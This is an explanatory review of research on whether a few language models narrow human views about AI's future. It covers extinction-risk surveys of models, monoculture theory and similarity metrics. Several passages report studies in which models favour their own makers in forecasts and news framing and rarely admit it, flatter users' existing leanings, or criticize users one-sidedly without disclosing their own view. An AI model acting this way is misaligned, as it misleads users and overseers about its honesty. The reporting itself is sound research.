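# Convergent answers from a few AI models and the range of human views about AI's future

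## The claim that a few models could narrow thinking about AI

Large language models are computer systems that produce text in reply to what a user types. A few of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions from people all over the world. Some of those questions are about AI itself, such as how dangerous it will become, how soon, and what governments should do about it. Computer scientists and psychologists have asked whether relying on a few shared systems makes people's decisions and views more alike. *Output homogenization* is the tendency of models' answers to the same open question to resemble one another more than the question requires.

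A policy aide drafting a briefing, a researcher choosing a next project and a student writing an essay might each ask a chatbot how dangerous advanced AI is. Even if they used different products and phrased the question differently, they would get much the same reply, that the danger is serious, that nobody knows how serious, and that experts disagree. Anyone who pressed for a number would likely hear something near 10%, the median that Kauk (2026) got from 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. All three would then write, plan and argue from much the same starting point.

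Whether this should bother anyone depends on five claims.

1. People consult models on questions about AI's future.
2. The answers they get are alike.
3. People move towards those answers.
4. Views across the group narrow as a result.
5. The narrowing does harm.

The worry is justified only if all of these claims are true, and each can be true or false independently of the others. For example, the aide may use the chatbot only to fix grammar, or the researcher may find the answer bland and ignore it.

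Suppose the aide puts the danger at 2%, the student at 20% and the researcher at 40%, and the chatbots tell all three that it is 10% (the figures are illustrative). If each moves 30% of the way towards that answer, they end at 4.4%, 17% and 31%. The gap between the lowest and the highest falls from 38 points to just under 27, but they still disagree and their order is the same. In general, if everyone moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the same number, the spread shrinks to 1 − *w* of its original size. If the chatbots had instead told the aide 0% and the researcher 80%, moving 30% of the way towards those answers would have pushed the two further apart.

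The claim that convergence is harmful needs its own argument, because people also converge when they learn something true. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) makes this point about the models, noting that developers want more accurate and less toxic answers and that both aims narrow the range of likely outputs. According to the paper, homogenization becomes undesirable when it threatens the diversity of what people know.

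### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

The text that a user types is the *prompt*. The model breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This random picking is called *sampling*, and it is why the same prompt can produce a different reply on a second try. A setting called temperature controls how random the picking is. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely token.

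Two people who ask the same model the same question are therefore getting two samples from the same probability distribution. If most of the probability is on answers that conclude "serious but uncertain", their replies will reach the same conclusion in different words. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on questions with many valid answers and found that raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, did not resolve the narrowness of their answers.

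The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a *base model*, which does little more than continue text. Given a question about the dangers of AI, it may continue in the style of a newspaper column, an angry forum thread or an exam paper, since its training text contains all of these. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they show it examples of good answers and often reward it for answers that human raters prefer. This makes one of the base model's many possible voices the default. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reports that training by reward has improved models' reasoning and reduced their variety of style and expression.

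One model may give similar answers when asked the same question many times (*within-model repetition*), and models from different companies may give similar answers to that question (*between-model similarity*). If only within-model repetition occurs, a student who wants a second opinion can get a different answer from another company's chatbot.

### Wording, ideas, opinions and strategies

"AI makes everyone think alike" could mean at least four things, and researchers have measured them in quite different ways.

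Narrowing is easiest to measure in wording. Sourati and colleagues describe experiments in which models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. The polished texts became more similar in complexity, and it became harder to predict an author's politics, personality, gender or age from them. This loss matters to doctors who look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in a patient's writing, for instance. But someone who has a chatbot tidy up an angry post against AI regulation presumably still opposes regulation. Two essays can be worded almost identically and still give very different estimates of the danger, such as 1% and 50%.

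The same article reviews controlled experiments on creative tasks. People who had ChatGPT's help produced more ideas in more detail, and their ideas were more similar to other participants' ideas. A person can come up with an idea without believing it, so these results are little evidence of what anyone believes.

For opinions, the article cites experiments in which people wrote with a model built to favour or disfavour social media. The writers tended to mirror the model's stance, and their answers in a later survey shifted too. This supports the claim that a model can shift people's opinions, but it does not show that this narrows the range of opinions in a group. If half the population used the favourable model and half the unfavourable one, opinions would spread out.

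A few models could also narrow the range of strategies that people consider. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reported on a study that put business dilemmas to seven models in 15,000 simulations. Each dilemma offered two options, such as using technology to replace workers or to assist them. Advice suited to the circumstances should have varied with them, but the models usually clustered on the same option, often even after the researchers reworded the prompt. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina, one of the researchers, compares the models to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular. The study did not measure what managers do with the advice.

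The range of strategies people consider can narrow even when their opinions still differ widely. The aide and a political opponent might disagree about how dangerous AI is but argue over the same three bills because both their chatbots listed those three. Something similar could happen in research. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses Messeri and Crockett's distinction between monocultures of knowers, where scientists share a standpoint, and monocultures of knowing, where they share a method. A field could have the second without the first if people of every background and opinion ran the same kind of experiment.

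### Where the argument came from

The modern argument began with hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They started from a familiar comparison with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region that grows a single crop. Their more surprising result is that relying on the same algorithm can do harm even without a comparable shock.

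In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy above the humans' at which each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the firms would do better if both kept their human evaluators.

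One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on a list is still better, on average, than the second. This gives the firm that hires second a reason to want its own list. If the firms share a list, it must take the second candidate, but with its own list it gets the first unless the rival has already hired that person. The other condition is that a firm gains from a less accurate rival, because the rival leaves better candidates available.

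The proof is short. Write U(A) and U(H) for what the firm that hires first can expect with the algorithm or with a human. For the firm that hires second, write U(AH) when its rival used the algorithm and it uses a human itself, and likewise U(AA) and U(HH). Now choose the algorithm's accuracy so that a firm facing an algorithm-using rival is exactly indifferent between the two methods:

U(A) + U(AA) = U(H) + U(AH)

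The left side is also the total value of the two firms' hires when both use the algorithm. When both use humans, the total is U(H) + U(HH). This is larger than the right side because a human rival leaves better candidates than the algorithm does, so the shared algorithm gives the lower total. If the algorithm is made slightly more accurate, a firm that was indifferent will definitely prefer it, but most of the gap between the totals will remain.

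Small numbers show the trap. Suppose there are three candidates and only the best is worth hiring. Suppose too that each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a human and by 0.45 for the algorithm. (This is the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use.) A firm's chance of getting the best candidate is then:

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
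|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Switching to the algorithm pays in either column. When both firms switch, each ends up at 43.9%, a little below where it began.

The loss here is tiny. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that even in a much broader version of the model, self-interested choices always leave the firms with at least half of the best achievable total (this is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, cited earlier). They call monoculture "not that bad", although losing half would still be a large loss.

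A bigger difficulty in applying the result to opinions is that it depends on rivalry. Two firms cannot hire the same person, but the aide and the student can both believe 10% without interfering with each other. The hiring model fits the researcher better, because two laboratories that pick the same project from the same chatbot's list duplicate work they could have divided.

Decision-makers often use systems that are similar but not identical. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to cover systems that share parts, such as training data, and studied the effects on the people being judged rather than on the firms. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the systems failed independently. If two screening tools each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, one would expect both to wrongly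 reject 1% by chance; if both wrongly reject 4%, the measure is 4. Sharing training data reliably raised the measure. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it, which surprised the researchers.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), a later paper Raghavan co-wrote, complicates these measurements. It shows that the evidence for excess agreement between models nearly disappears in some cases once the analyst allows for some questions being harder than others, since models can agree on easy questions simply because they both get them right.

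In an opinion article, Sourati and colleagues extended the concern from decisions to thought, drawing on linguistics, psychology and computer science to discuss language, perspective and reasoning. They describe a loop in which models favour common patterns, people absorb those patterns and write more text that contains them, and developers train the next models on that text. They acknowledge that schools and books standardize people too, but argue that readers have to work a book's ideas into their own thinking, while a chatbot gives them finished reasoning. They also grant that too much diversity makes it harder for people to coordinate and communicate. The loop is the article's boldest claim and the hardest to check. Separate studies support separate steps, but Sourati and colleagues say that the field lacks studies that follow users' reasoning over time.

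*What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, a post on LessWrong, compares the models to a consultant whom millions of people hire at once, each believing the advice is personal. Its best argument is that two people who disagree can each move towards the other, but a user can do little to shift the model and so does most of the moving. The post adds that a model with one moral aim passes that commitment on to millions of people who never chose it. It cites *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), which argues that AI safety researchers should treat homogenization as a central concern.

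The asymmetry is less complete than the post suggests. Models often defer to the user within a conversation, sometimes to an absurd degree. In *AI in Government*, the forum writer prue (2025) recalls a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became excessively agreeable. A model that agreed with everyone would leave the range of views roughly unchanged. prue, however, fears that different models will make the same mistakes. In the post's closing scenario, several governments consult models with similar designs and overlapping training texts, and all the models mistake minor military drills for preparations for war. prue admits that the scenario is somewhat absurd.

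### Why AI's future is a hard case

Someone who follows a chatbot's recipe finds out the same day whether it was any good. Some questions about AI also get an answer fairly soon, such as what score the next model will reach on a given test, but most of what the aide needs to know can't be checked so quickly. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to correct it, so if the models share a mistake about it, people won't discover the mistake from a series of bad results.

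This also makes the hiring result less reassuring. The guarantee that Kleinberg and colleagues proved assumes, roughly, that for any two candidates the advice is more likely than not to rank them correctly. They show that if there is no limit on how badly advice can violate that condition, there is no limit on the loss either. An employer can look back at past hires to see whether the rankings were useful, but there is no such record for checking a chatbot's view of whether runaway AI is a bigger danger than AI-assisted terrorism.

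A student can check an answer about chemistry in a textbook, but there are few settled facts to check an answer about AI's future against. Experts disagree about the danger of AI, and Kauk warns that a smooth summary may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

The advisers also come from companies with a financial stake in the answer. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested how 21 models from seven AI companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a question closer to the aide's: how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The prompt mentioned that the user was thinking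 of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower chance when that company was Anthropic, their own maker. GPT models showed no such bias, and a Gemini model was slightly biased against Google. The Claude models' answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate.

These biases distort answers, though Betley and colleagues note that they are often small. They do not obviously make answers more alike, since favouring its own maker pulls each company's models in a different direction. An interest that all the companies share, such as having the public see AI as important and manageable, could pull every model the same way. Both studies compare how a model treats its own maker with how it treats the others, so a bias shared across the industry would not show up in their results.

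## What models say when asked about AI's future

The most direct test of whether models agree about AI's future used a single question about extinction. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put it to nearly every general-purpose model on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to models from many developers. Kauk excluded models built for narrow jobs such as coding or translation, and a few that gave no usable answer, which left 241 models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to the maximum. The experiment took 3,330 queries and cost about 35 dollars.

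The question came word for word from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asks for the probability that advances in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and sets no deadline. Each model also had to give a 90% interval (a range it was 90% confident contained the right probability), choose the most likely cause from a list of four, and justify its answer in 150 words or fewer.

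Of the researchers, 1,321 had answered the same question. Their answers and the models' compare as follows:

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, is five times as large for the researchers as for the models. Neither group's answers are clearly more pessimistic, since the models have the higher median but the lower mean. The groups differ mainly at the extremes. At least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, and at least one in twenty answered 70% or more. Only about one model in twenty answered above 15.8%, and about one in twenty answered below 3.5%.

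Newer models' estimates are even closer together. Kauk split the models at their median release date, 5 March 2026, and found a standard deviation of 5.5 points among the older half and 3.4 among the newer. The estimates did not rise or fall detectably with release date, but the upper ends of the 90% intervals did rise. Newer models therefore tend to give more similar best guesses, with more uncertainty around them.

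Price made a clearer difference. A typical model priced at 3 cents per million input tokens put the risk at 7.0%, and one priced at 16 dollars put it at 13.2%. Expensive models are usually more capable, though price is a rough measure of capability. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, by about two percentage points at this level, but a joint test of all the regions fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Longer reasoning barely changed the best guess. Compared with medium reasoning effort, maximum effort raised the top of the interval by 2.7 points, and turning reasoning off lowered it by 1.5.

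The models chose loss of control over AI, which the prompt called "rogue AI", as the cause in 88% of answers. They chose competitive pressure between companies or countries in another 10%, and accidents and poor safety practices inside organizations in 1%. They almost never chose malicious use, the category that included AI-assisted bioterrorism.

### How much of the agreement comes from the method

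Each model's figure in the table averages at least five answers, but each researcher answered only once. Averaging removes some of the randomness of sampling, so the models' figures look more alike than the single answers that users see.

The size of this effect can be estimated from the reliability that Kauk reports for a single run, which is 0.54. Roughly, 54% of the variance in single answers (variance is the standard deviation squared) comes from lasting differences between models, and the other 46% is chance. Averaging five answers leaves the first part alone and divides the second by five:

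0.54 + 0.46 ÷ 5 = 0.632

The standard deviation of single answers should therefore be √(1 ÷ 0.632) ≈ 1.26 times that of the averages, or 4.6 × 1.26 ≈ 5.8 points. That makes the researchers' spread about four times the models', rather than five. The estimate is rough because the reliability figure covers models at all their reasoning settings, while the table covers only their defaults.

The gap remains even under much less favorable assumptions. If the models did not differ at all and every difference between their averages were luck, single answers would have a standard deviation of about √5 × 4.6 ≈ 10.3 points, or closer to 11 after allowing for 43 models whose figures average two reasoning settings. That is still less than half of the researchers' 23.0.

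Given the reliability figure, two answers from the same model should typically differ by about two-thirds as much as two answers from different models (√0.46 ≈ 0.68). A student who wants a second opinion would therefore get somewhat more variety from another company's chatbot than from asking the first one again, but not a great deal more.

A harder problem is that the human answers are three years older than the models'. Researchers may have come closer to agreement since 2023, and no newer answers to the same question are available to check. Public figures still disagree widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists a 99.99% estimate of AI doom from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people are not a representative sample, and journalists tend to quote people with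 striking views. But most of the researchers' disagreement would have had to disappear for their answers to become as uniform as the models'.

Some of the human range is probably not reasoned disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Researchers' answers can also depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that median dates in the same survey differed by more than 69 years between questions about the full automation of labour and about "high-level machine intelligence", which sound like much the same event. Haste, rounding and confusion probably account for some of the 23 points, and losing that part would do no harm.

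The models were tested with only one wording, in English. This may be the most serious limit on the result, because users phrase questions differently. Two polls by the software vendor Opper suggest that wording matters. In one, Opper instructed 49 models to ignore other people's estimates, build a mathematical model and calculate the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Their median estimate was 21%, although the question also covered a broader set of disasters. In the other, the *AI Roundtable Poll*, three of five models settled on a risk of 26% to 50%, and the other two were more optimistic. Informal polls by a company are weak evidence, but if these are even roughly right, people who phrase the question differently could see a much wider range of numbers than 3.5% to 15.8%.

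The models also had no web access, whereas a consumer chatbot might search for recent estimates and find the ones Axios collected. The prompt required a number in a fixed format, which ruled out the vaguer reply many users would get. A simple count of models also gives an obscure model as much weight as the one behind ChatGPT.

The near-unanimity about causes is less impressive than it looks because a forced choice records only each model's first choice. Suppose every model gave loss of control a 40% chance of being the main cause, competitive pressure 30%, malicious use 20% and organizational failure 10%. Loss of control would then get 100% of the answers. The question may also have favored loss of control, because it was about the disempowerment of the whole human species. That outcome fits runaway AI better than it fits terrorists or dictators, who would presumably keep power for themselves.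 Kauk had no human answers on causes to compare with the models'.

The likely cause of a disaster could matter more to a policy aide than its probability. Two aides could agree that the risk is 10%, but one who sees runaway AI as the main danger might look first at rules for testing and containing models, while one who worries about bioterrorism might start with who can buy synthetic DNA.

### A wider spread in 2024

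An earlier study found far less agreement. In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 leading models for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI comparable to humans across a wide range of tasks, would arrive by late 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of about 12% and a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The abstract attributes the highest figure to GPT-4o, but the paper's tables attribute it to pplx-70b-online and list GPT-4o at 45%.

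The two studies used very different prompts, so they don't show that models disagreed in 2024 and had converged by 2026. Davide and colleagues defined the arrival of AGI by a series of feats, including winning a journalism prize under a human pen name and running a multinational company for a year at record profit. They told every model to start from a base rate of 1% and asked for an estimate derived from a mathematical or statistical model.

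Most of the models then claimed to update the 1% by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. From the same starting point, Reka-Core arrived at 3%, GLM-4 at 8% and Yi-Large at 38%. The differences come from the strength each model assigned to the evidence, which the prompt didn't specify. A prompt that asks for a best guess and a short justification leaves less room to improvise.

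The models' age could still have played a part. Nearly all of the models in Kauk's study came out after June 2024, so it includes few from the generation Davide and colleagues tested. The fall from 5.5 to 3.4 points within the 2026 study is better evidence of convergence, because every model in that study received the same prompt.

Davide and colleagues also noted that the models' median was close to the researchers' forecast of a 10% chance by 2027. The similarity means little, because the models were forecasting for 2030 under a different definition and, as they acknowledge, the two groups had different instructions.

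### When the user mentions a company

Real users tell chatbots about themselves, and irrelevant details can shift a forecast. Betley and colleagues measured this with their would-be investor's question about the AI bubble and another about AGI. In the AGI question, the user has seen a post in which Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, argues that they are not the way to AGI. The post tags an AI company, and the user asks how likely it is that any company will reach AGI through language models by 2035.

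The experimenters wrote seven versions of each question, six naming a different company and one naming none, and worded each version in three ways. They collected 1,000 answers for each combination, or 21,000 per model for each question. Since only the name changed, a consistent difference between companies had to come from the name.

The table shows how many percentage points a model's average estimate moved when the prompt named its own maker instead of another company. Figures are averages over the three wordings.

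| | Bubble pops within five years | AGI through language models by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

A company benefits from a lower number in the first column and a higher one in the second. The Claude models also showed favouritism on the AGI question, though Opus 4.6 showed only a little. The GPT models' differences were small and changed direction between wordings. Most of Gemini's shift on AGI came from the casual wording, where the gap was 9.7 points.

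The result on the bubble might be reasonable if a model took the user to be asking whether the named company in particular is a safe investment, since the name would then be relevant. Betley and colleagues found some reasoning of this kind, and it largely explains Gemini's shift there. This reading doesn't fit the Marcus post, which mentions the company only in passing, because the question is explicitly about any company.

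These shifts, including the one of 6.5 points, are modest. But the spread between models in the extinction study was also modest, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. An incidental mention of a company can therefore affect an answer about as much as the choice of chatbot, though the comparison is loose because the questions differ.

The results are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so they were more likely to find problems in those models. A neutral result may also mean only that a model has no preference for its maker, and other preferences could still affect its answers. OpenAI's models did show some favouritism in the news-story experiment by Finke and Casper. On a scale where 1 would mean total partiality to the maker, OpenAI's models scored 0.036, Anthropic's 0.047 and xAI's 0.148. However, that experiment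 tested how models discuss bad news, not how they make forecasts, and it included older OpenAI models. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model was the least partial.

Users had little chance of spotting the bias in the forecasts, because it only appears when one compares thousands of answers and the models rarely admitted to it. Betley and colleagues had another model check the final answers and the reasoning text before them (often only a summary) for an admission that the company tie had skewed the estimate. For any one model and question, at most 3.2% of reasoning texts and 1.7% of final answers contained one. The GPT and Gemini models never made such an admission, though the GPT models showed little bias. On the Marcus post, most answers did not mention a conflict of interest.

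### From forecasts to advice

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a bias towards AI itself that models from every company might share. They asked 11 models for ranked lists of five recommendations about investments, study, careers or startups. None of the prompts mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study or startups, 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

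Advising a student to specialize in AI implies a forecast about AI's future, though it may well be a good one. Nobody can say how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so Trabelsi and colleagues also tested the models on salaries, which can be checked against official American records. They matched about a thousand AI jobs with non-AI jobs by occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

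In a follow-up, changing an ordinary job title to an AI one, and nothing else, raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. The real difference between the paired jobs was 2.7%. All 11 models overestimated AI salaries more than other salaries. The experiment can't show whether commercial interest contributed, because excited writing about AI in the training text could produce the same error.

None of these studies shows which AI policies models favour, and no published test seems to have asked a range of models what governments should do about AI and compared their recommendations. One of Finke and Casper's 25 prompts touches on the subject by asking whether a news story is a reason to regulate the company in it more. Shown a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, a DeepSeek model answered that the allegation did not justify more regulation of DeepSeek. Finke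 and Casper picked that answer as an extreme example, so it is weak evidence of the usual reply.

The closest substitute is a study of public policy in general. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues gave six models 50 contested policy questions, such as whether a universal basic income should replace means-tested welfare. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, a user who leaned one way or the other asked for help thinking the question through. Two other models scored how strongly each reply backed either side.

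Of the six models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly supported whichever side the user already leaned towards. Grok 4.6 pushed the side it had chosen itself. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

If models treat AI policy the same way, the simple story that they narrow people's views is less convincing. An aide and a political opponent who both use the GPT model would each get better arguments for what they already thought. Claude usually wouldn't give either of them a recommendation. Only Grok would pull them both in the same direction. However, every user in the experiment stated a lean, so the results may not apply to people who have no view yet, as is probably true of many people on AI policy.

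The supportive replies were not entirely neutral either. Across all the study's topics, including moral dilemmas and software choices, Pradhan and colleagues found that 46% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly when the model had chosen the opposite side, compared with 16% when it had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had its own view.

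The study also gives a reason for caution about the 10% figure, since the extinction estimates were forced answers. When forced to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, but it stated no view of its own in any of its 282 scored replies to users who wanted help. A student who asks such a model an open question about the danger of AI may not get a number unless they insist on one.

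## How alike models' open-ended answers are, and how this is measured

Answers to the extinction question were numbers, which are easy to compare, but a chatbot asked how AI might change the world answers in paragraphs. To measure how alike those paragraphs are, researchers have to convert the text into numbers, and the method they choose strongly affects the result.

### Turning answers into numbers

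Most studies use an embedding model, a program that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers called a *vector*. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. One popular embedding model produces 384 numbers per text. A vector can be pictured as an arrow, and *cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

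similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

As a simplified example, suppose a vector has three numbers. The first measures how much a text reads like a chatbot's metaphor about time, the second how much it is about rivers, and the third how much it is about thieves. (The numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings.) "Time is a river" might get (2, 1, 0) and "time is a thief" (2, 0, 1). The products of the matching numbers add up to 4 and each vector has length √5, so the similarity is 4 ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8. The score is high because the metaphors share a topic and a form, even though they express different ideas. A pancake recipe would have zeros in these three places and a nonzero number in a fourth, so its similarity to either metaphor would be 0.

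A similarity score therefore means little without a baseline, the score expected if the answers did not agree in the way that matters. A score of 0.8 looks like strong agreement when the baseline comes from the pancake recipe, but it is no evidence of agreement when the baseline comes from a pair of different metaphors for time.

Researchers can also sort answers into groups. A clustering algorithm groups answers whose vectors lie close together, and the number of groups depends on the algorithm and its settings. Alternatively, a person or a language model can label the idea in each answer.

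Simply counting the groups would give an idea that came up once the same weight as one that came up eighty times. The *effective number* takes shares into account. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. Suppose eight of ten answers compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64, and the effective number is e^0.64 ≈ 1.9. Ten answers split evenly between river and thief would give exactly 2. The two results are close even though one idea dominates the first set and two are tied in the second, so it also helps to know the share of the most common answer.

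### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models answer alike. The study used 100 open-ended queries from logs of real chatbot conversations, including requests for a metaphor about time and for a social media motto. In the main analysis, 25 models each answered every query 50 times, with fairly random sampling.

To measure how much a model repeated itself, Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of its 50 answers to a query. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave the same motto, which is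 less surprising because the same company makes both.

The only baseline for these scores was the similarity of randomly paired answers from the whole pool, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Nearly all of these pairs were answers to different queries, so the comparison shows that the answers were on topic but not that they shared ideas.

Jiang and colleagues reduced the vectors of 1,250 metaphors about time to two dimensions and plotted them. They wrote that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one around "time is a river" and one around "time is a weaver".

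### One river, not two clusters

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined these results. Jiang and colleagues shared answers from 43 of the models they had tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues collected new metaphors about time and 11 other topics from 15 models, most of them newer.

The two clusters were an artifact of plotting the answers in two dimensions. Reducing vectors to two dimensions discards much of what distinguishes them, and in the new answers those dimensions kept only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Three clustering algorithms run on vectors with more dimensions always found more than two clusters per topic, but their estimates ranged from 4 to 52, so they are a poor guide to how many ideas there are.

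Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use vectors. They had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read the answers and record what each one compared time to. Some answers made several comparisons. Of the 750 new answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving.

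This correction hardly makes the models look more original. There was one very common idea and many rare ones, rather than the two common ideas that Jiang and colleagues saw. The effective number of comparisons in the new answers was 6.23, but much of that variety came from 132 answers that offered several metaphors to choose from, and only five of the 15 models gave such answers. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river and the effective number was 1.86.

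Time was also one of the least varied topics. Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea in samples of 100 answers per topic, with these results for five of the twelve:

| Metaphor about | Share of answers with the commonest idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 71.5% | 1.57 |
| Time | 68.0% | 1.63 |
| Love | 41.0% | 3.31 |
| Silence | 24.0% | 3.95 |
| Nature | 23.0% | 4.90 |

The effective numbers are somewhat too low because they exclude ideas that appeared in fewer than ten of the 100 answers. Even so, models clearly repeat themselves much more on some topics than on others, which the river example alone could not show.

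### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues' more important criticism is of the pancake-recipe comparison. As a baseline, they proposed using pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They used clustering on 50 queries and Claude Fable 5's labels on 15 to find such pairs.

Two answers to the same query that expressed different ideas typically had a similarity score of 0.72 when ideas were identified by clustering and 0.70 when they were identified by labelling, compared with 0.11 for answers to different queries. Of these different-idea pairs, 32% scored above 0.8 by clustering and 20% by labelling. Much of the similarity that looked like convergence on ideas would therefore appear between any two answers to the same query.

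Some convergence remained. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of same-query pairs exceeded 0.8 in similarity in one of their tests. That is 1.9 times the baseline rate for different-idea pairs found by clustering and 3.1 times the rate for those found by labelling. These ratios are rough, since the 61.2% came from 25 models on 100 queries under unusual sampling settings and the baselines came from 43 models on 50 queries or fewer. The baselines also consist entirely of models' answers, so if all chatbots write about a topic in much the same style, that style raises the baselines too and hides some real similarity.

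The same data show that cosine similarity is an imprecise measure of whether two answers share an idea. Given one pair of answers that shared an idea and one pair that didn't, the pair with the shared idea scored higher only about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Neither team had human answers to the same queries. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most people would do so if a stranger asked them for a metaphor. If so, the models would be copying human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online in a small pilot but did not use them, because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

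### Sampling and prompting

In the original version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers needed to fix the problem during training. They based this on a test of min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens that its inventors had promoted as making text more varied. The 61.2% figure comes from this test. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, and that min-p is a particularly bad test case. Its inventors had asked people to rate the variety of its output, and a reanalysis of those ratings found no advantage over ordinary sampling.

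Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time" and its counterparts for the other topics, collecting 50 answers per model for each. The most effective version described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the average dissimilarity between answers (1 minus their cosine similarity) by 30% across the pooled models. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, it reduced the share expressing the most common idea from 48% to 34%.

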